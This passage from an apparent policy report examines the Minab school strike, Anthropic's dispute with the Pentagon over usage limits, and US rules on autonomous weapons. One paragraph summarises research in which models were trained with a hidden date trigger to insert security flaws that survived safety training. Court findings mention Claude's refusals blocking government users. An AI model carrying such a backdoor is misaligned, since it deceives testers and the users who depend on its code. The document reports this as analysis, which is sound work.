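| Record | What it could settle | Who probably has it |
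|---|---|---|
| Database entry for the site, with its history | Who last confirmed that the site was military, and when | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Analysts' notes and imagery reports | Who noticed the school, and where the information went | The intelligence agencies |
| Maven's activity logs | Whether the software proposed the site, and whether a warning appeared | Central Command and the Pentagon's AI office |
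| Software version and settings | Whether Maven could have displayed the note | The Pentagon's AI office and Palantir |
| Approval of the strike | Who approved it, and what they had looked at | Central Command |

The government controls nearly all of this but would probably need Palantir's engineers to interpret some of it. That would give Palantir a part in investigating its own product, as Raytheon had after the Gulf War.

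The logs may also be worse than the table implies. After American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Either the records didn't exist or couldn't be searched, or the military preferred not to answer. If the records were missing or unsearchable and nothing changed before 2026, even an honest investigator may be unable to say what Maven contributed at Minab.

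### What the inquiries have produced

The military began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Central Command received the findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. An official told CNN that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is believable, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't publish a partial account. On November 26, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon still had not released its findings. CNN also found that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike.

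Members of Congress have mostly written letters. In March, House Democrats asked whether Maven had been used to pick the school as a target, Air Force Times reported, and Senate Democrats also sent a letter. Senators sought an investigation into whether the Pentagon's preference for adopting AI over governing it had led to faulty operations (Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). Democrats held neither chamber at the time, so they couldn't force an answer. The September hearing took place before the House's human rights commission, which doesn't control the Pentagon's budget. UN-backed experts said that month that American strikes in Iran may have included war crimes, but that question concerns the attacks' legality and doesn't require anyone to open Maven's logs.

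Reporters have found out much more than Congress has, but they still have only descriptions of a report, given by people who chose which parts to describe.

### Human error or safety failure?

The argument over what to call the accident began within weeks. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published on March 18, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. In April, an OECD monitoring service classified the strikes on the day of the accident as an AI incident (*US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War*, 2026). Its entry is machine-written from press coverage, so it is no more reliable than the articles it summarizes.

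There is a good case for blaming people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, lists earlier disasters, including a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. A closer precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which happened without AI, partly because military databases still had the embassy at its old address. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the military has a duty to take whatever software it uses.

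The system may still be at fault even if the people using it made the mistake. If the share of outdated records stays the same and the military strikes ten times as many sites in a day, it will hit about ten times as many wrong sites. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up the old kind of error, in which nobody challenges a false assumption. The Pentagon's testing manual calls for testers to judge the operator and the software together. By that standard, an interface that lets a hurried officer click past a warning about a possible school has a safety problem, even if the code ran correctly.

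If the Pentagon labels Minab an error by its staff, the natural remedies are discipline, training and a cleaner database. If it labels Minab a failure of the whole targeting system, someone has to retest Maven with tired officers and outdated records, and perhaps block strikes on any site that nobody has checked recently. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. So the Pentagon, which has just made Maven permanent, largely decides whether Maven needs retesting.

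A vendor can influence that decision without lying. It can answer the narrow question of whether its code malfunctioned without addressing the broader one. With so many companies involved, each can also say, perhaps truthfully, that its own part worked. A source close to Anthropic, for example, told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. Vendors can also give journalists information when the government won't talk. Pirate Wires published a long profile of Palantir's military work that included details of what may have caused the bombing. The profile drew on military case studies, demonstrations of Palantir's products, and interviews with its staff and a senior Pentagon official. The details may be accurate, but the profile relied mostly on Palantir and its customer, the military.

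There is no proof that Palantir's account has changed what investigators wrote. Officials have their own reasons to prefer an explanation that doesn't implicate a system they have just adopted. Leaks about over-reliance on AI suggest that at least some officials didn't accept that narrower explanation.

The accident may even help Palantir sell more software. If it happened because two systems weren't connected, the obvious repair is to connect them, which is Palantir's business. The Decoder noted that AI is supposed to close the gaps the investigation exposed. In November TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that the company was focusing on civilian protection. That focus could do some good, since Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. A tool that compared every target record with recent imagery might have detected the playground. But the Pentagon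 would be buying a remedy from a company that says there is no evidence its product failed, and without the logs outsiders can't tell whether the remedy would have worked at Minab.

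## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

On February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, the language model inside the Maven Smart System. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human oversight. Most contractors that publicly argue about military AI want fewer conditions on it. Anthropic also wanted the Pentagon as a customer, but it lost its place in the Pentagon's systems because it insisted on these limits.

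### How the laboratories came to want military work

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on military uses of its models from its usage policy. Later that year, Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies, and Anthropic began offering Claude to them through Palantir and Amazon. In December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril on defenses against drones. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

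Anthropic was a willing supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and said that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The company also made Claude Gov, a version of Claude with looser rules than the commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute, Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

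Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that prohibition and couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into the model. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have minded the prohibition at first, since it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

### Two refusals

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

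Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because, Amodei wrote, current models weren't reliable enough to run them. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense one day. He also said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance was mostly about what the law allows. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. A few analysts could never read them all, but a language model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. A clause that allows every lawful use would allow this unless Congress or a court prohibited it.

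Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for either purpose. If that was true, the two sides were fighting over who had the right to rule out those uses, but Parnell's assurance didn't bind his successors.

### From negotiation to blacklist

Between December 4 and March 4, Amodei traded polite emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei in person, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

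If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use in the first case and as essential in the second.

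Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted that "Leftwing nut jobs" at Anthropic had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

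The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower. Anthropic said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should decide?

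Hegseth's argument can be separated from his insults. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can defund or outlaw a program, but nobody outside Anthropic can remove Amodei for setting the wrong limits. A military that buys software from dozens of companies also can't easily operate if each one sets its own rules and defines surveillance differently.

The government's best practical evidence is Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but if an officer has to reach the company before using the software while missiles are incoming, the company has something close to a veto. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions, and Amodei said it had never objected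 to a particular operation.

Anthropic's case starts with its knowledge of its own models. In an email of January 15, Amodei told Michael that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including how they fail. An aircraft maker that says its drone can't fly safely in a storm is similarly describing its product, not trying to direct military operations. The Pentagon, whose testing manual leaves out generative AI, had little comparable knowledge of its own. A company may also ordinarily decline to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

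This argument works well for weapons, but only up to a point. The drone maker can warn pilots about storms in its manual, but a commander can still order the flight if the alternative is worse. Anthropic wanted a prohibition, and knowing how a product fails doesn't by itself give its maker the right to prohibit a use. To justify one, Anthropic has to rely on its freedom to refuse a sale. That argument is sound for new contracts but weaker once the military has built the product into its operations.

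The argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a claim about reliability. But its main point was that the law is out of date. Many people would agree, though engineers have no special authority on that question, and the usual remedy is to pass a new law. The best defense of Anthropic is that nobody should have to take part in something they think is wrong while they wait for Congress to act.

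Neither argument justifies what the government did next. If the Pentagon found Anthropic's terms unacceptable, it could have stopped buying Claude, and the court said it was free to do so.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

At first, the refusal put little of Anthropic's revenue at risk. The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. In February the company said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the agreement accounted for at most about 0.7 percent of annual revenue. Refusing also helped Anthropic's image. The company presents itself to business customers and potential recruits as the careful AI lab, and within days of the ban Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. If a weapon running Claude had killed the wrong people, the damage to that reputation could easily have cost Anthropic more than the contract was worth.

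Anthropic also campaigns for AI regulation. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have accused it of stirring up fear to win rules that would burden smaller competitors.

By February 26, though, Amodei knew that Hegseth was threatening far more than one contract. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, along with half or more of its revenue from contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It gave those figures in a lawsuit, where it had good reason to choose high ones. The government responded by citing news reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, but those reports covered a period after the court had suspended the measures. Even a much smaller loss would have exceeded the value of the contract, so greed is a poor explanation for the final refusal. Conviction and concern for its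 reputation may both have played a part.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued twice on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws and each sends challenges to a different court.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 law on sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
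| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | March 26: suspends the measures | April 8: leaves the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| On free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, closely examined the Pentagon's evidence and found a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle. Anthropic's staff testified that a deployed model is static and that the company can't access it, and the government had no evidence to the contrary. By the summer, the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According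 to the district court, the only remaining difference between Anthropic and its rivals was "trust", and Michael had linked the loss of trust in his memo to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges disagreed, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. They noted that Anthropic builds refusals into its models and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

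Judge Lin had found similar incidents much less serious. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals because they were using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had also talked with another software vendor and questioned Claude's use in the military operation. Press reports identified the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

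The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The 2018 law covers the risk that anyone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, which could include a supplier with strong views. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words point to other kinds of threat. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision spectacular overreach, while her colleague Neomi Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box".

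Both sides' arguments about black boxes create problems for them. If the Pentagon can't tell by testing whether a vendor has hidden something in a model, it has a reason not to let any such model fire weapons, which was half of Anthropic's position. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon tests every new Claude model before using it. But in 2024 Anthropic's own researchers had trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and a tester who didn't know about the trigger could easily have missed it. The general worry isn't foolish, though nobody has shown that Anthropic would do this to a customer.

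The government's conduct makes it hard to believe that it feared sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities. News reports in the court record said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model.

As of December 2026, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law still stands. Judge Lin ruled against the wider measures, including the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.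 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A victory might come too late to matter much to the military. The Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered Claude's removal within 180 days of March 5, or by September 1. On September 10 the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow.

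### What the rivals signed

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected the same two limits and that the Pentagon should offer the same terms to every laboratory. He also opposed the designation of Anthropic. OpenAI then published part of the contract, so readers can compare the company's statements with the terms it signed.

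OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Under the contract, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The contract therefore doesn't require human control where those rules don't. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen it by rewriting them. That protects against later changes, but the rules at signing already allowed some autonomous weapons.

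The surveillance terms in OpenAI's first deal with the Pentagon mostly restated existing law. After several days of criticism, the two parties added a sentence saying the system shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the company had rushed the deal. The addition is an improvement, though "intentionally" leaves room for a search aimed at foreigners that also collects a lot of information about Americans.

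| Company | Limits it announced | Wording of the agreement | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibits both | None |
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons | Any lawful purpose, with limits tied largely to existing rules | Runs the models in the cloud with its own filters and cleared staff |
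| Google | No domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | Any lawful government purpose; says the models should not serve those uses, but gives Google no veto (press reports, April 2026) | Not public |
| xAI | None | All lawful uses (press reports, February 2026) | Not public |

Anthropic had the strictest wording but the least ability to check whether the Pentagon was following it. OpenAI's wording is looser, but its filters and staff could in principle notice misuse. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of its messaging "straight up lies". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer, and he apologized for the memo a week later. Outsiders can't tell whether he was right about the safeguards, because they don't know what OpenAI's staff would do if they saw something that was legal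 but alarming.

The defense technology firms sided with the government. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, argued on X that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should control the military. Alex Karp of Palantir warned in early March that technology companies that turn against the military are inviting the government to nationalize them. Both men had said similar things for years. Their companies sell to the Pentagon and had little to lose from an "any lawful use" clause. Palantir did have a practical problem, because someone had to replace Claude in Maven during a war.

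In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to refuse the same two uses as Anthropic. The signers said the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that another would give in. In March, a group of AI employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic, saying the punishment would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

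OpenAI signed its agreement anyway, and Google agreed to classified work that spring. In 2018 Google's employees got the company to leave Project Maven, but the Pentagon had to find only one replacement. By 2026 several laboratories were ready to sell to the Pentagon, and a walkout at one would mostly have helped the others. The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to publish a contract with no limits, but Altman also had to consider customers and journalists, so it is difficult to say how much the employees contributed.

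### Advisers on their own risks

During its dispute with Anthropic over the company's warnings, the Pentagon had contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to predict the dangers that their own future models might pose. Biddle (2026) published details of the contracts in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, after The Intercept sued to obtain them. The companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which would help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise", according to contract language quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

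Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest. She pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether such companies were fit to help design safeguards. She prefers independent assessments and thinks letting laboratories judge risks with "life-or-death consequences" subverts democracy.

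Her objection is strong if the forecasts replace independent testing and weaker if they add to it. A laboratory sees its next model months before anyone else, so officials would be foolish to refuse to hear from it. But they also need their own evidence to check its advice, as the CIA had during the missile gap. Since the 2025 cuts, the Pentagon has had fewer independent testers to provide that evidence.

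A paid adviser also has an incentive to describe dangers that the customer can address, especially by buying another product. Anthropic instead warned against a use of its own product when it said Claude wasn't ready to control weapons. Other laboratories have seen what happened to Anthropic after it put such a warning in its contract terms. They can still give the same advice privately, but the Pentagon is free to ignore it and the public may never hear of it.

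### Can a usage policy be a safety norm?

A norm has to apply to more than one seller, because the Pentagon needs only one that is willing. Adding competent suppliers therefore weakens a private limit, even if every new supplier is as scrupulous as the first. Suppose that four laboratories have equally good models, and that each has a 70 percent chance of refusing some use that the Pentagon wants. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. With eight laboratories, it falls to about 6 percent. These figures are invented, and real companies watch one another closely, so one company's refusal, or its decision to give in, can lead others to do the same.

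The laboratories could avoid this by all keeping the same limits, as the employees wanted. But a formal agreement among competitors not to sell could lead to an antitrust case, and each company would still gain by leaving it.

Usage policies do have some effect. The Pentagon took more than six months to replace Claude, so a supplier whose product is hard to replace can at least cause delay. Anthropic's refusal also started a public argument about "any lawful use" that probably contributed to the extra sentence on surveillance in OpenAI's contract. But the White House's 2026 order against vendors switching off or altering their models reduces suppliers' leverage in the next dispute.

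There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any laboratory's model for either of the two purposes Anthropic refused. If it tried to, the main obstacles would be its own directive and any relevant laws, because Anthropic's policy would no longer apply and OpenAI's contract largely refers to those same rules.

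## Rules for autonomous weapons in the Pentagon, Congress and the United Nations

In the United States, the main rule on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012. It requires senior officials to approve some of these weapons first. It does not ban them or require a "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and a Senate committee voted to turn the directive's review process into law. In November, opposition from the United States and Russia kept a UN conference from opening treaty negotiations. Companies have argued for and against limits on these weapons for years, but governments also have their own military reasons to resist limits.

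### What makes a weapon autonomous

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that a person can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

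If an officer sends a drone after a particular column of enemy tanks, the drone counts as a semi-autonomous weapon because the officer has selected a specific group of targets. If the officer instead tells it to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, it counts as an autonomous weapon because the officer has selected only a type of target. The drone, warhead and recognition software could be identical in both cases. The label depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, which an outsider can't tell by inspecting it.

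### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Three officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design lets commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the intended time and area or, if it can't, will stop or request operator input. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials look for evidence from realistic tests and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

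For most programs, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so a company can build and demonstrate a prototype before the first approval. Any operational use requires the later approval, even if the company calls the product a prototype, because the directive counts such use as fielding. A working group advises the three officials. Its members must all be government employees or active-duty troops, so vendors can't be members, although much of the technical evidence has to come from them.

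The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if the military doesn't intend to use them in any autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

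To qualify for the exemption, a supervised weapon must select only equipment as targets, not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. But a weapon that targets only equipment can still kill the wrong people, as when Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyberweapons or unarmed machines.

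### Has any weapon gone through the review?

In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either nobody had proposed a weapon that was both lethal and autonomous enough to require the review, or any such weapon had received a waiver. A Congressional Research Service report that year, cited in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), also found no weapon known to have gone through the review.

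The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. A spokesperson gave much the same answer that September, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a spokeswoman would not say in November whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. At the time, the Pentagon was planning to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026.

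Although nobody used the procedure for seven years, it may have discouraged the services from proposing reckless weapons. It may also have encouraged companies to design products that fit an exemption. The Pentagon could show which happened, without revealing secrets about particular weapons, by publishing a count of exemptions, approvals and waivers. Under the 2023 directive, its buyers are supposed to document every exemption.

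### "Ensure" or "sufficient confidence"

The table compares the 2023 text with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | Measures "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | Measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Failures | Minimize failures "that could lead to unintended engagements" or to loss of control | Minimize "the probability and consequences of failures" |
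| Limits on an attack | Intended time | Intended time and area |
| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on drones must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Waivers | Can't cover the legal review | No such exception, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews |

In its announcement, which ASDNews reposted as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon said the core of the policy was unchanged. It attributed the update to new technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment. These reasons explain why officials revised the directive but not why they replaced the word "ensure".

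The new phrase is more accurate, though it is easy to read as a lower standard. No amount of testing can ensure that a weapon works, since even after 300 flawless flights the failure rate could be about 1 percent. The section on testing in the 2023 text still begins with "to ensure". The directive's weakness is that nobody can tell how much confidence is sufficient. It makes the research and engineering office responsible for work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it contains no numbers.

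The 2023 glossary also puts no number on the acceptable level of unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that commanders didn't mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. It explains that minimizing failures means reducing such attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. This is sensible, because a weapon that never fires is useless. But the officials who decide what is acceptable work for the department that wants the weapon.

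The missing rule on lost radio links probably matters less than it seems, because a drone that selects its own targets when jammed would count as autonomous under either version. It would therefore need the senior review unless another exemption covered it.

Human Rights Watch objected more broadly that neither version of the directive does anything to curb the spread of autonomous weapons. That is true, but the directive sets out how these weapons are approved and was never meant to stop them from spreading.

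### The 2024 memorandum and the order to rewrite

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It also barred them from relying on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

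None of this is still in force, because the White House rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the same order that dealt with vendors switching off their models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. The replacement calls for testing and for AI that people can steer and control. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the replacement's language on civil liberties as lip service.

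The order also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. The deadline passed on September 3, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

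The debate about the rewrite is partly over definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system. On that view, the Pentagon might have to review a targeting system like Maven even if a person approves each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors an update over a new set of definitions. Vendors have a large stake in the outcome because a change of definition could determine whether a product needs the senior review, even if the product itself didn't change.

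### Founders for and against

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of Google's DeepMind, sent an open letter to the UN convention that was discussing autonomous weapons. They warned that such weapons could let wars move faster than people can comprehend, and asked governments to find a way to prevent this. Newspapers described the letter as a call for a ban, although it never used that word. Most of the signers didn't make weapons, so they gave up little by signing. By 2026 Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms.

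Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies made a narrower pledge in October 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. They added that they did not object to the weapons governments already used. These companies sell to factories and warehouses, and public fear of armed robots would hurt their business. Ghost Robotics, which sells robot dogs to the military and had let another company mount a rifle on one, was not among the six. In this case the companies' positions closely matched their customers' interests.

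In its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included technology executives, argued against a global ban on autonomous weapons. It said these weapons could comply with the laws of war if engineers designed and tested them properly and a human commander authorized their use. It also doubted that anyone could verify a ban or that Russia and China would comply with one. But it wanted all nuclear powers to promise that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons.

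Newer arms companies have argued for autonomy more bluntly. TechCrunch reported that Palmer Luckey of Anduril told an audience in 2024 that there was no moral high ground in a land mine that can't distinguish a school bus from a Russian tank. He has also pointed out that navies have used automatic missile defenses for decades. His co-founder Trae Stephens told TechCrunch that an accountable person should be part of every lethal decision.

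That autumn, Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL who co-founded Shield AI, said nobody in America wanted weapons that make the final decision to kill. His company's software flies aircraft without GPS or a radio link, which is valuable when an enemy is jamming both. Jamming is a strong reason to make flight autonomous, but that doesn't require software to choose targets. A drone that finds its own way to a target an officer picked is semi-autonomous, so Shield AI can sell a great deal of autonomous flight software without the senior review.

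### Do autonomous weapons spare civilians?

There are good reasons to think that autonomous weapons could be more discriminating than soldiers. A machine doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can wait for a clearer view because nobody dies if it is shot down. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, said in 2021 that it was a moral imperative at least to pursue "this hypothesis". Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the weapon, the target and the place.

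Luckey compares autonomous weapons with land mines, which are a poor standard. Most countries have banned antipersonnel mines because they kill indiscriminately, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover mines. A new autonomous drone would more often replace a guided missile or a remotely piloted drone, so those are the better standard.

Accuracy figures can also mislead if they leave out where the weapon operates. Take a drone that classifies vehicles correctly 99 percent of the time and attacks everything it classifies as military. (The figures are invented.)

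| Where it hunts | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 200 | 800 | 198 | 8 | 4 percent |
| City outskirts | 10 | 990 | 10 | 10 | 50 percent |

The drone is equally accurate in both places, but half of its attacks near the city hit civilians because almost everyone there is a civilian. That makes the geographic limit the Pentagon added in 2023 useful. A human crew with the same error rate would do no better, so the machine should be compared with people under the same conditions. Outsiders have little evidence for that comparison beyond the Pentagon's 2024 figures for Maven, in which people did clearly better.

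The argument is strongest for distinctive equipment such as radars and warships. It is much weaker for people, because a surrendering fighter may look almost the same on camera as one about to shoot. The argument also supports more testing, since without independent tests nobody can know whether a particular weapon can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

### Will rivals build them anyway?

The other main argument is that China and Russia will build autonomous weapons whatever America does. The implications are less obvious, but the claim itself is very likely true. Bajak reported that many countries were working on drone swarms and that neither China nor Russia had signed an American-initiated pledge on the responsible use of military AI.

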